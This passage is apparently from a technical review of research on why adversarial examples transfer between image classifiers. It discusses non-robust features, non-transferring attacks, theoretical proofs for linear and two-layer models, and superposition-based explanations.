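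Goh (2019), in *Robust Feature Leakage*, measured the effect on CIFAR-10. He trained a new linear classifier on the relabelled images using only the ten features of an existing linear classifier whose robustness he could verify mathematically. The new classifier scored 23.5% on ordinary test images after random relabelling and 6.81% after fixed relabelling. He concluded that robust features explain at least 23.5 of the 88 points of accuracy with random relabelling, and found no leakage with fixed relabelling.

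The 88 seems to be a slip, since it matches the 87.9% for restricted ImageNet, and the CIFAR-10 figure is 63.3%. Guessing would give 10%, so Goh's classifier recovered 13.5 of the 53.3 points above chance, about a quarter. This is a lower limit, since a nonlinear classifier might extract more. The fixed-relabelling result of 43.7% is therefore stronger evidence for non-robust features, despite its lower accuracy.

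### Perturbations that fool only one network

Nakkiran (2019), in *Adversarial Examples are Just Bugs, Too*, asked whether an adversarial example has to contain useful features. He trained a ResNet18 on CIFAR-10 as the source, plus ten more from fresh random starts. An ordinary targeted attack repeatedly moves the image so as to lower the source's loss for the wrong class t. Nakkiran's version lowers a sum of two losses:

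loss of the source for t + average loss of the ten other networks for the correct class y

The first term pushes the source model towards the wrong class, and the second keeps the other ten models' predictions correct. He then tested the examples on a newly trained ResNet18 that he had not used to make them, and counted a transfer only if the model predicted the chosen class t. He also repeated the fixed-relabelling experiment with each set of examples.

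| Perturbation limit | Attack | Fooled the source | Fooled a new network | New model's accuracy, correct labels | New model's accuracy, shifted labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8 levels per value | Ordinary | 99.6% | 52.1% | 23.7% | 40.4% |
| 8 levels per value | Nakkiran's | 98.6% | 0.8% | 2.5% | 75.9% |
| Length of 2.5 | Ordinary | 99.9% | 82.5% | 33.2% | 27.3% |
| Length of 2.5 | Nakkiran's | 99.3% | 1.7% | 2.8% | 70.8% |

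The rows for the ordinary attack provide a comparison missing from the 2013 paper, because the source and the new network share a design and a training set but differ in their random start. The new network gave over half of the examples the specific label the attack had chosen. However, the perturbations were large, with a length of 2.5, five times the limit that Ilyas and colleagues used on CIFAR-10.

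Nakkiran's examples fooled the source network almost as often but hardly ever fooled the new network. A network trained on them learned the visible content and ignored the perturbations. He concluded that "whether adversarial examples are features or bugs depends on how you find them". In *Generating Adversarial Examples with Controllable Non-Transferability* (2020), Wang, Zhang and colleagues later made examples on CIFAR-10 and ImageNet that fool a network of one architecture but not chosen networks of other architectures.

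The accuracies of 2.5% and 2.8% slightly exaggerate how little Nakkiran's perturbations teach a new network. The second term in Nakkiran's loss keeps out features of the wrong class, but it can also add features of the correct one. With fixed relabelling, those added features predict the shifted label and push accuracy on the correct labels below the 10% expected from guessing. Random relabelling avoids this problem, because features of the original class then don't predict the new label. Crawford, Khanna and colleagues (2026), in *Adversarial Samples Are Not Created Equal*, ran both versions. Ordinary adversarial examples gave accuracies of 62.0% with random and 33.4% with fixed relabelling, close to the 2019 results. Examples made by Nakkiran's method gave 11.3% and 7.8%. The 11.3% is the better measure, and it means that the non-transferring perturbations taught a new network almost nothing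 about class t.

Nakkiran also built a dataset that, he argued, has no non-robust features under any reasonable definition. The images are all black or all white with slight noise in each pixel, and 10% of the labels are wrong. A linear classifier can separate the two classes even under very large perturbations. But when he trained a ResNet18 on 10,000 of these images until it fitted 99.9% of them, including the wrong labels, a shift of 0.01 per pixel changed its prediction on almost every test image. When he stopped training after one pass through the data, the network was robust. Here the vulnerability comes from overfitting, which Szegedy and colleagues had argued could not be the whole explanation. He did not test whether these adversarial examples transfer.

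### Features of the data or faults of the model

Engstrom and colleagues replied that they had meant to claim only that some adversarial examples come from useful features, so that a model with every fault removed would still be vulnerable. They welcomed Nakkiran's result as support for the link between useful features and transfer, since the examples he had designed not to transfer were also useless for learning. When they added his dataset to their plot of the five architectures, it fell on the same trend line.

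This is better evidence than the original five points, because Nakkiran kept the architecture and the training images the same and changed only the perturbations. Both transfer and learning collapsed. The two sides mostly agree on the facts, but it is still unclear how many of the examples an ordinary attack finds are of each kind.

Crawford and colleagues tried to count *adversarial bugs*, their term for adversarial examples that hardly affect networks other than the source network. For each source network, they trained four more of the same design from different random seeds and measured how much the perturbation changed the four networks' average output on an image. They divided this change by the typical difference in output between ordinary images of the original class and the target class. A score of 1 means that the perturbation changed the other networks' output as much as replacing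 the image with one of the target class would. A score near 0 means that their output hardly changed, so the example counts as a bug.

The table gives the share of successful examples on CIFAR-10 that scored below 0.10. The last column is for a network trained with sharpness-aware minimisation, a method that looks for weights whose loss stays low when the weights change slightly.

| Limit per value, in levels | Ordinary training | Sharpness-aware training |
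|---|---|---|
| 1 | 64.3% | 27.8% |
| 3 | 39.6% | 16.2% |
| 5 | 14.5% | 3.8% |
| 8 | 0.2% | 0.2% |

Most of the smallest successful perturbations were specific to the source network, but almost none of the larger ones were. In the 2013 experiments, perturbations also transferred little at minimum distortion and much more after they were amplified.

The scores alone don't prove that there are two kinds of example. A short perturbation in a direction that all the networks share could also score low, if it fooled the source but stopped before the other networks' boundaries. A second test makes the distinction more convincing because it used the same limit of 16 levels for both groups, so size can't explain the difference in results. Crawford and colleagues randomly flipped, cropped, rotated and recoloured the adversarial images. Ordinary examples kept their wrong label 95.1% of the time. Examples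 made by Nakkiran's method kept it only 3.9% of the time, and 85.7% went back to the correct label.

Sharpness-aware training also seems to affect only one of the two weaknesses. It reduced the share of bugs at the lower limits, but the average perturbation length needed to change what the other networks recognised stayed at 0.38. Adversarial training raised that length to 1.61.

Crawford and colleagues measured transfer only between networks with the same design and training data. Some of their "bugs" might still fool a network that shared the weakness, and some of their "features" might be patterns found only in the CIFAR-10 training set. *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Superposition* (2025) proposes another cause, that networks represent more features than they have units.

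### The same wrong answer or a different one

If a perturbation adds features of class t, other networks that use those features should also classify the image as t. Waseda, Nishikawa and colleagues (2021), in *Closer Look at the Transferability of Adversarial Examples*, therefore distinguished between a *same mistake*, where the target network gives the same wrong label as the source, and a *different mistake*, where it gives another wrong label. They used only images that both networks had labelled correctly and whose perturbed versions fooled the source.

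On CIFAR-10, a set of clothing pictures, and STL-10, another set of small photographs, most adversarial examples that transferred caused same mistakes. Networks made more same mistakes the closer their decision boundaries were. But different mistakes occurred even between nearly identical networks. On STL-10, a one-step targeted attack caused them in about 20% of cases between networks that had the same design and initial weights and differed only in the random order of the training images and similar details of training. Larger perturbations increased the number of same mistakes without reducing the number of different ones.

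Waseda and colleagues suggest that a single perturbation can contain features of two classes, and that two networks may weigh them differently. To check that this is possible, they computed perturbations that sent one network to a random class and a second network to another random class. They then relabelled the images twice, once with each network's class, and trained new networks on both versions. These are the accuracies on ordinary CIFAR-10 test images:

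| Networks attacked together | Labels used | New ResNet-18 | New VGG-16 |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18 and VGG-16 | ResNet-18's class | 51.3% | 53.9% |
| ResNet-18 and VGG-16 | VGG-16's class | 10.2% | 71.0% |
| Two ResNet-18s with the same initial weights | First network's class | 50.1% | 54.1% |
| Two ResNet-18s with the same initial weights | Second network's class | 59.2% | 58.9% |

In seven of the eight cases, the new network learned a good deal, so the same images contained useful patterns for both classes. The exception, 10.2%, is no better than guessing. It might mean that a ResNet-18 can't use the patterns VGG-16 relies on, but the failure may be specific to that dataset or training run, since a new ResNet-18 reached 53.7% in the same condition on STL-10.

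The experiment shows that a perturbation can be designed to carry features of two classes. It doesn't show that this is the usual reason models make different mistakes under an ordinary attack, and Waseda and colleagues leave open whether other mechanisms contribute.

They also tried attacking two source networks at once, reasoning that this should favour features that many networks use. When they added a DenseNet-121 to a targeted attack on a ResNet-18, the number of images on which a VGG-16 made the same mistake rose from 426 to 842 out of 5,000. The number on which it made a different mistake fell from 250 to 216, but the joint attack also fooled the ResNet-18 less often. As a share of the examples that did fool the ResNet-18, different mistakes rose slightly, from 5.5% to 7.2%. The increase in same mistakes came from images that would otherwise not have fooled the VGG-16 at all.

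One of their side results bears directly on Szegedy et al. (2013). Attacks that search for the smallest perturbation hardly transferred between networks on CIFAR-10. They didn't even transfer to an earlier version of the source network, saved after 80 of its 100 passes through the training data. If 20 passes can move the decision boundary enough to stop a minimum-distortion example from working, low transfer of such examples is weak evidence about whether two networks share features.

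*A Little Robustness Goes a Long Way* (2021) reports that, as measured by targeted transfer, ordinary networks don't share features to any substantial degree, while networks with a little adversarial training do. A slightly robust network's features overlapped with those of every ordinary network tested, but no ordinary network's features overlapped much with those of all the others. The earlier claim by Ilyas and colleagues that "any two models are likely to learn similar non-robust features" now looks too strong for networks of different designs.

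### Other ways of training

The networks in the experiments above had all learned from labelled images. Li, Wang and colleagues (2023), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Real Features*, asked whether non-robust features are still useful to networks that learn without labels. They compared ordinary supervised training with three alternatives:

- *contrastive learning* trains a network to give similar outputs for two altered copies of one image;
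- *masked-image modelling* hides parts of an image and trains the network to fill them in;
- *diffusion* training adds noise to an image and trains the network to remove it.

They built their datasets by a second method from the 2019 paper. The method changes one image until a trained network's last hidden layer responds to it as it does to a second image, then gives the changed image the second image's label. With an ordinary network, the changes are small and look like noise, and the result is a non-robust dataset. An adversarially trained network produces a robust dataset, in which the changed image resembles the second one. Ilyas and colleagues had reached 87.7% accuracy on CIFAR-10 after training on a non-robust dataset and 85.4% after training on a robust one, so the two seemed about equally useful for supervised learning.

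Li and colleagues trained a network in each of the four ways, added a linear classifier on top, and divided its accuracy by the accuracy the same method achieves with ordinary images. On CIFAR-10, the lowest of the four ratios was 0.791 for the robust dataset and 0.307 for the non-robust one. The contrast was similar on Tiny-ImageNet, a set of small photographs in 200 classes. The non-robust dataset's ratio there was 0.645 with supervised training but only 0.141 with diffusion. Li and colleagues concluded that non-robust features are shortcuts that suit one way of training.

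Similarly, adversarial examples with changes of up to 4 levels transferred well among a ResNet, a DenseNet and an Inception network, all with supervised training. They transferred poorly between networks trained in different ways, even when both were ResNets. The comparison between ResNets matters most because the masked-image and diffusion networks also had different architectures.

Part of the gap between training methods comes from the attack used. When Li and colleagues computed adversarial examples with the full contrastive objective, a classifier's accuracy fell only from 78.5% to 70.3%. A simpler objective, which only pushed the network's output away from its original value, lowered accuracy to 33.2%. This was still far above the 0.78% that remained after an attack on the supervised objective.

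None of this contradicts Szegedy and colleagues, who did not list the training objective among the hyperparameters. One of their six models, the autoencoder classifier, had a hidden layer that learned without labels, and some examples transferred to and from it. Li and colleagues' results do limit the range of models to which the cross-model claim applies, but they also depend on a different meaning of "useful". Ilyas and colleagues required only that a feature predict the label, which a shortcut does. Li and colleagues also require it to help with other tasks. That is a reasonable test of whether a feature captures something important about an image, but not of whether it causes transfer between classifiers.

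There is a similar dispute about the robust dataset. Ilyas and colleagues used ordinary training on it and got a network that kept 48.2% accuracy under perturbations of length 0.25, compared with 4.5% for ordinary training on ordinary images. Engstrom and colleagues took this as proof that vulnerability depends partly on the data, since the training method had not changed. Later tests with stronger or larger attacks found less robustness. Crawford and colleagues measured 42.2% accuracy under perturbations of 3 levels per value but only 2.0% at 8 levels, compared with 61.6% at 8 levels for an adversarially trained network. They found that the network had gone back to using non-robust features. Changing the data therefore helps against small perturbations but does not determine which patterns in the data the network uses.

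### Medical images and unaltered photographs

*Useful nonrobust features are ubiquitous in biomedical images* (Mouton, Rabe and colleagues, 2026) repeated the random-relabelling experiment on five sets of medical images. The new networks scored well above chance on all five. On tissue slides, for instance, they scored 59.2%, compared with 11% for guessing and 88.6% for ordinary training. The study used only random relabelling, so robust features may account for part of this performance, as Goh found on CIFAR-10.

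Mouton and colleagues also tested the networks on blurred, noisy or otherwise degraded copies of the test images. On four of the five sets, the accuracy of networks that had learned only from perturbations fell to barely above chance. Ordinary networks also became less accurate. On the degraded tissue slides they scored 24.9%, while adversarially trained networks scored 45.8%. Non-robust features therefore seem to depend on how the images were produced. If so, networks trained on two halves of one collection should share more of these features than networks trained on collections from two hospitals, although Mouton and colleagues did not measure transfer.

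Non-robust features can also cause errors without an attack. Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Jammers*, compared an ordinary ResNet-50 with an adversarially trained one on 50,000 unaltered ImageNet photographs. The ordinary network was right and the adversarially trained one wrong on 10.0% of the photographs, and the reverse was true for 4.3%. Removing fine detail from the photographs that only the adversarially trained network got right let the ordinary network label up to 31.8% of them correctly. Some of that recovery is expected, because any change to images that a network got wrong will correct a few of its answers.

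More surprisingly, when the fine detail of these photographs was moved onto others, the ordinary network gave the new photograph the old wrong label only 0.17% of the time. The detail misled the network only in combination with the image it came from. This does not fit well with the view that non-robust features are separate patterns an attacker can add to any image, though these were naturally occurring errors, not computed perturbations.

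## Proofs and artificial datasets where transfer must or need not occur

Experiments show how often adversarial examples transferred between particular models. A proof can give conditions under which different models must share a weakness, and an artificial dataset can show that accurate models don't have to share one. The existing proofs cover only simple models, and some allow perturbations of any size.

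### A perturbation along the difference of class means

Tramèr and colleagues asked whether adversarial examples must transfer between any two models that are both accurate and both vulnerable to attack. They first looked for conditions under which this is true. They considered two classes, with labels y = +1 and y = −1, and classifiers of the form

f(x) = w · φ(x) + b

where φ turns the image into a list of features and the sign of f(x) gives the label. In a linear classifier, the features are the pixels themselves. In a neural network, φ is everything before the last layer.

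Let δ be half the difference between the average +1 image and the average −1 image. The attacker moves each image along δ towards the other class. The perturbation depends only on the data, so the attacker needs no source model.

The argument is simplest for a linear classifier that makes no errors on two equally common classes. The average of y f(x), the score in favour of the correct label, is then w · δ. Moving an image by δ toward the other class lowers its score by the same amount. The average distance to the boundary along δ is therefore half the distance between the class means, whatever the weights are.

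For classifiers that make some errors, Tramèr and colleagues assume that the cosine Δ between w and δ is positive. If L is the error rate, the average length needed is at most

‖δ‖ + 4L × (length of the longest input) / Δ

The perturbation is small if the class means are close together and the error rate is low compared with Δ.

For other classifiers, the same argument applies to the average features, but the attacker can change only the pixels. The change to the pixels must therefore move the features mainly along the difference between their own class means. Write α for the movement along that difference and β for the movement at right angles to it, both in units of half the difference. The theorem requires Δ to be much larger than the error rate, and

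average of −yα ≥ 1 + ((1 − Δ) / Δ) × average of |β|

Its conclusion is only that the perturbation fools the classifier with a probability above zero.

The condition also seems to contain a mistake. The proof assumes that if w has a cosine of Δ with one direction, its cosine with a perpendicular direction is at most 1 − Δ, but it can be as large as √(1 − Δ²). At Δ = 0.51, the factor in front of |β| should therefore be about 1.69 instead of 0.96. Linear classifiers are unaffected because their β is zero.

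Tramèr and colleagues tested the perturbation at a length of 4 on MNIST's 3s and 7s. This is a distortion of 0.143, more than twice the average minimum distortion for the sigmoid networks in Szegedy et al. (2013). Some images showed a faint "ghost" of the other digit, but the correct labels were still obvious.

| Model | Accuracy on ordinary images | Accuracy on shifted images | Cosine Δ | Meets the condition on φ as printed |
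|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 98.2% | 39% | 0.55 | Yes |
| Quadratic | 99.3% | 51% | 0.51 | Yes |
| Fully connected network | 99.3% | 43% | 0.68 | Yes |
| Convolutional network | 99.9% | 76% | 0.79 | No |

Every linear or quadratic model they found without a positive Δ had low accuracy. They concluded that any accurate pair of linear and quadratic classifiers for this task will share adversarial examples. For the quadratic model, this conclusion depends on the condition still holding with the larger factor. The measured fall to 51% doesn't depend on the theorem.

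The same idea worked on other tasks. On all ten digits, with changes of up to 0.3 per pixel, accuracy fell to between 2% for a linear model and 66% for a convolutional network. On an Android malware dataset, changing an average of fewer than 10 of 1,000 features reduced a linear model's accuracy to 65% and a neural network's to 72%.

For linear classifiers, this result is relevant to both of Szegedy et al.'s findings. The class means and the error rate are properties of the whole data distribution, so the argument applies to any accurate linear classifier, whichever sample it learned from. A neural network learns φ from its training images, so the condition has to hold for each network separately.

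However, the theorem concerns a perturbation built from class means, while Szegedy and colleagues computed theirs on a source model, and the two can point in very different directions. The shortest perturbation that fools a linear classifier is parallel to its weight vector, and the weight vector of Tanay and Griffin's least regularised classifier was almost at right angles to the difference of class means. Two classifiers can both be vulnerable along the difference of means without being vulnerable to each other's shortest perturbations.

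### Accurate models with separate weaknesses

If two models learn from sets of pixels with none in common, there is no reason to expect an attack designed for one to work on the other. Tramèr and colleagues asked whether adversarial examples could also fail to transfer between models that use the same pixels.

Tramèr and colleagues began with a linear and a quadratic model for telling 3s from 7s, both more than 98% accurate. With perturbations of length 4, computed from the gradient, more than 60% of adversarial examples transferred between the two models. They define the transfer rate using only images that both models labelled correctly and whose perturbed versions fooled the source model.

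They then allowed pixels to be negative and altered two pixels near the centre of every image. The two pixels have opposite signs in a 3 and the same sign in a 7, so their product identifies the digit perfectly. A quadratic model can use this product, but a linear model can't.

After training on these images, both models were still vulnerable, but to different perturbations. The ordinary gradient attack fooled only the linear model, while changing the signs of the central pixels fooled only the quadratic one. (Reversing both signs would leave the product unchanged, so the attack presumably reverses only one.) An attacker had to combine the two perturbations to fool both models.

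This also shows why the condition on φ matters. If each arrangement of signs is equally common, each altered pixel has a mean of zero in both classes. Shifting an image along the difference of class means then does not change these pixels, even though the quadratic model relies on their product.

The example shows that models can be accurate and vulnerable to adversarial examples without sharing them. Its perturbations came from attacks that weren't designed to prevent transfer, unlike Nakkiran's. This doesn't contradict the transfer that Szegedy et al. measured on ordinary digits, and Tramèr and colleagues left open whether models can also fail to share adversarial examples on a natural dataset.

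It also varies the kind of model rather than the training set. Two quadratic models trained on separate samples of the altered digits would probably both learn the product, and an attack on one would then work on the other. Having different weaknesses from other models also would not protect a model from an attacker who can copy it closely by submitting queries.

### A direction shared by all linear separators

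In *A Geometric Perspective on the Transferability of Adversarial Directions*, Charles, Rosenberg and Papailiopoulos (2018) proved results about directions rather than complete perturbations. They call v an *adversarial direction* for a classifier at a correctly labelled point x if the classifier gives x + cv a different label for some positive c, however large.

They start with a set S of labelled points in two classes that a linear classifier can separate without error. Many linear classifiers may do so. The *maximum-margin* classifier, with weight vector w*, is the one whose boundary lies as far as possible from the nearest points. Moving any point of S along w* towards the other class eventually changes its label under every linear classifier that separates S.

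The proof uses a standard fact about maximum-margin classifiers: w* = Σ αᵢyᵢxᵢ, where no αᵢ is negative and Σ αᵢyᵢ = 0. For any other separator with weights w and offset b,

w · w* = Σ αᵢyᵢ (w · xᵢ) = Σ αᵢyᵢ (w · xᵢ + b) > 0

Adding b changes nothing because the αᵢyᵢ sum to zero. The separator labels every xᵢ correctly, so yᵢ(w · xᵢ + b) is always positive, and therefore the result is too. Moving along w* therefore changes the other classifier's score in the same direction, and a long enough step changes its label.

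The proof shows that if w* has length 1, any step longer than the maximum margin makes every separator misclassify at least one point of S. Charles and colleagues make the stronger claim that one fixed length works for every separator and every point, but this doesn't follow. For example, if one class contains (0, 1) and (10, 1) and the other contains (0, −1) and (−10, −1), the maximum-margin direction is vertical. Separators with a nearly vertical boundary also label all four points correctly, but the steeper the boundary, the further (10, 1) must move down to cross it, so no single length is enough for all separators.

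The theorem also doesn't imply that an attack on one separator finds the shared direction. Charles and colleagues illustrate this with two linear classifiers for which perturbing an input along the shortest path to either one's boundary doesn't fool the other.

### Independent training sets

Charles and colleagues extended the result to two linear classifiers trained on separate random samples from the same distribution, which is the situation in the 2013 split-data test. Each sample has n points, and the classifiers may make errors. The assumptions are:

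- no input is longer than R, and neither weight vector is longer than B;
- the two training processes are independent;
- each classifier labels at least a share 1 − ρ of its own training points correctly with a score of at least 1.

The training method doesn't matter otherwise. With a probability of at least 1 − 4/n², one direction is then adversarial for both classifiers on at least

(1 − 2ρ)n − 2BR√n − 4√(n ln n)

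points from each training set.

The proof first shows that a classifier meeting these assumptions must also do well on the other classifier's training points. Both classifiers therefore correctly separate a large common set of points, so the maximum-margin direction of that set works on both.

Szegedy et al. used halves of MNIST with 30,000 points each. For n = 30,000 and ρ = 0, the formula guarantees a positive number of points only if BR is below about 80. This limit is higher for larger samples.

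A similar theorem covers classifiers with more than two classes, including softmax classifiers like those in the 2013 cross-model test. It concerns two classes at a time. A long enough step raises the score of the second class above that of the first, although a third class may end up with the highest score.

This theorem comes closest of these proofs to Szegedy et al.'s cross-training-set finding. It explains why two linear classifiers trained on separate samples can't have entirely unrelated weaknesses. But it doesn't cover the sigmoid networks they tested or limit the size of the perturbation.

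### Two-layer networks

Charles and colleagues restricted their neural networks to one hidden layer, whose units set negative values to zero, and a single output. The weights leading to the output can't be negative, and the network gives the label +1 if the output passes a positive threshold.

These restrictions make the region labelled −1 convex, so it is an intersection of half-spaces. If the network correctly labels one −1 point and one +1 point, the +1 point lies outside at least one of these half-spaces. That half-space contains the −1 point, so the direction from the −1 point to the +1 point leads out of it. Every other point labelled −1 will also leave the region if it moves far enough in this direction.

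Charles and colleagues state the theorem for networks that correctly classify the same set S, and only for points labelled −1. But the proof requires only one correctly labelled point from each class, so it also applies to networks trained on disjoint sets if they agree on those two points.

The proof requires so few assumptions because its conclusion is weak. If the two points are pictures of a 3 and a 7, the direction is the difference between the pictures, and adding all of it to the 3 produces the 7, which people wouldn't call an adversarial example. Charles and colleagues describe limiting the perturbation's size as a natural extension of their work.

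In their results, the direction that works on these networks also works on linear classifiers, but the maximum-margin direction need not work on the networks. They construct an example from three points, with (−1, 1) and (1, 1) in class +1 and (0, −1) in class −1. As printed, their network mislabels two of these points, but a simpler one demonstrates the claim. It computes |x₁|, the size of the first coordinate, and answers +1 if this is at least 0.5 and −1 otherwise, which labels all three points correctly. The maximum-margin direction is straight up, and moving the third point up by any distance leaves |x₁|, and therefore its label, unchanged.

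Charles and colleagues trained 50 neural networks of one design and 50 linear SVMs, each on 10,000 random MNIST images. They then computed adversarial examples, limiting the change to each pixel to values from 0.01 to 0.40. Examples computed for one model often fooled other models of the same type. Network examples also fooled SVMs much more often than random perturbations did, but SVM examples fooled networks only slightly more often than random perturbations did.

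The training sets in this experiment overlapped. If each was drawn independently at random from the 60,000 training images, two sets would share about 1,700 images on average. The weak transfer from SVMs to networks doesn't hold for all linear models. In Szegedy et al. (2013), examples from the strong-decay softmax fooled the sigmoid networks far more often than those from the weak-decay softmax.

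### Superposition

Researchers have more recently looked for the cause of transfer in how networks store information. A hidden layer represents an image as a list of numbers, one for each unit. Many researchers think of each property the network detects as a direction in the space of such lists, and call these properties features. The word here means something inside the network, not a pattern in the pixels.

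*Superposition* means that a layer represents more features than it has dimensions. The features' directions then can't all be at right angles, so activating one feature also slightly activates others. This interference usually does little harm, because an ordinary input activates only a few features at a time.

An attacker can activate many features at once. If the attack changes feature i by dᵢ, and its direction overlaps a target feature's direction by eᵢ, the target changes by Σ dᵢeᵢ. Changing a hundred features by 0.1 each, with overlaps of 0.1, shifts the target by 1.

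*Adversarial Attacks Leverage Interference Between Features in Superposition* (Stevinson, Prieto et al., 2025) studied this in an artificial task. The input is k groups of numbers, most of them zero, and the correct class is the group with the largest sum. A network compresses the input into m numbers, with m smaller than k, and uses them to compute a score for each class. Because the researchers knew the rule, they could recalculate the correct class after each perturbation. They counted a perturbed input as adversarial only if the network's answer changed and the correct one did not.

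If W is the matrix that compresses the input and u_c contains the weights for the score of class c, the most efficient way to raise class t relative to class s is a perturbation in the direction

Wᵀ(u_t − u_s)

The overlaps between the classes' directions therefore determine which inputs the attack changes. Perturbations from an ordinary iterative attack had average cosine similarities of 0.92 to 0.97 with this prediction, compared with about 0 for random perturbations.

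When m equalled k, the network could give each class its own perpendicular direction, and 1,000 attempts produced no adversarial examples. With m fixed at 2, accuracy under attack fell from 98.7% with two classes to 11.1% with eight. Superposition was therefore enough to create the vulnerability, though Stevinson and colleagues don't argue that all adversarial examples require it.

### Correlated inputs and transfer

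Stevinson and colleagues then varied which groups of inputs tended to be active together. In one condition, all inputs were independent. In the second, they linked the classes in pairs. In the third, they arranged the classes in a circle, so that neighbours were often active together. For each condition, they trained ten networks from different random seeds and compared all 45 pairs.

The table gives results from *Adversarial Vulnerability from Interference Between Features in Superposition*, the version published at the International Conference on Machine Learning in 2026. Similarity is the correlation between the cosines between class directions in one network and the corresponding cosines in the other. The transfer rates are for networks with m = 2.

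| Input correlations | Similarity, 6 classes in 2 dimensions | Similarity, 90 classes in 30 dimensions | Transfer rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.18 | 0.17 | 5% |
| Pairs | 0.47 | 0.25 | 33% |
| Circle | 0.92 | 0.80 | 98% |

An earlier version of the paper, based on 25 pairs, reported transfer rates of 18%, 32% and 94%. The order is the same, but the rate for independent inputs is quite different.

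Stevinson and colleagues explain the pattern by *interference avoidance*. A network makes fewer errors if features that often occur together interfere little. When features are strongly correlated, few arrangements of them work well, so networks trained from different seeds end up with similar ones. The researchers also prove that if two networks' internal directions differ only by a rotation or reflection, the best attack on one is also the best attack on the other, because such a change leaves the overlaps between directions the same.

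This is good evidence that the structure of the data can determine how much attacks transfer, because the researchers changed the correlations and kept the task the same. It is less direct evidence that similar data produce similar interference, because both networks in every pair learned from the same kind of input. The experiment therefore doesn't show how transfer falls as two networks' data become less alike.

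For image classifiers, Stevinson and colleagues report measurements of interference between classes but no transfer rates. They trained vision transformers on CIFAR-10 and other photograph datasets, with a narrow layer before the class scores. Networks trained from different seeds had similar interference, with correlations on CIFAR-10 of 0.99 for a two-dimensional layer and 0.80 for a ten-dimensional one.

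The similarity also disappeared when Stevinson and colleagues took a transformer already trained on millions of ImageNet photographs and adapted it to CIFAR-10, where it reached almost 100% accuracy. The classes were then about equally spaced, in an order that varied at random between runs. The researchers suggest that networks trained only on CIFAR-10 share an arrangement because the same classes are hard for all of them to distinguish. If so, interference in the last layer may explain less about transfer between highly accurate networks.

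### Superposition in a toy model and in ResNet18

*Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Superposition* (August 2025) makes the broader claim that superposition may be the main cause of adversarial examples. Its experiments concern vulnerability, not transfer.

The researchers trained small networks to compress 100 features into 20 hidden units and reconstruct them. They controlled superposition by changing how often each feature was active, since networks use more superposition when features are rare. More superposition generally made the reconstructions easier to disrupt, though this vulnerability dipped where the networks arranged features in opposite pairs. Adversarial training reduced superposition, so changing either superposition or robustness changed the other.

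In ResNet18 networks trained on ImageNet, the researchers could control robustness but not superposition. They measured superposition indirectly, by training a sparse autoencoder to describe a layer's activity with a few features from a large list. The autoencoders reconstructed the activity of adversarially trained networks more accurately, which they took as a sign of less superposition. An iterative attack also raised the average number of active features in the last stage from 126 to 351. These results fit the theory but don't show that superposition caused the errors.

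The paper proposes an explanation for transfer but does not test it by computing a perturbation on one network and trying it on another. If two networks put the same features in superposition, an attack that exploits the overlap in one should work on the other. The researchers expect different networks to overlap the same features because networks tend to overlap features that rarely occur together, and the data determine which features those are.

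### What superposition implies for disjoint training sets

Neither superposition paper trained networks on disjoint sets of real images. In Stevinson and colleagues' artificial task, different seeds may have changed the random inputs as well as the initial weights. Even so, such a task can supply as many examples as training needs, while each network in the 2013 split-data test had only 30,000 digit images.

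The theory still suggests that networks trained on two large random samples from one collection should develop partly similar interference, because the samples contain nearly the same correlations. But a weak correlation measured on 30,000 images has a standard error of about 1/√30,000, or 0.006. Strong correlations would therefore be nearly the same in the two halves of MNIST, while very weak ones could differ. If networks also arrange their features according to those weak correlations, some perturbations would transfer between networks trained on different halves and others would not.

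That would fit the drop in transfer that Szegedy et al. measured. An experimenter could test the idea by checking whether networks trained on the same half of the training data with different seeds have more similar interference than networks trained on different halves.
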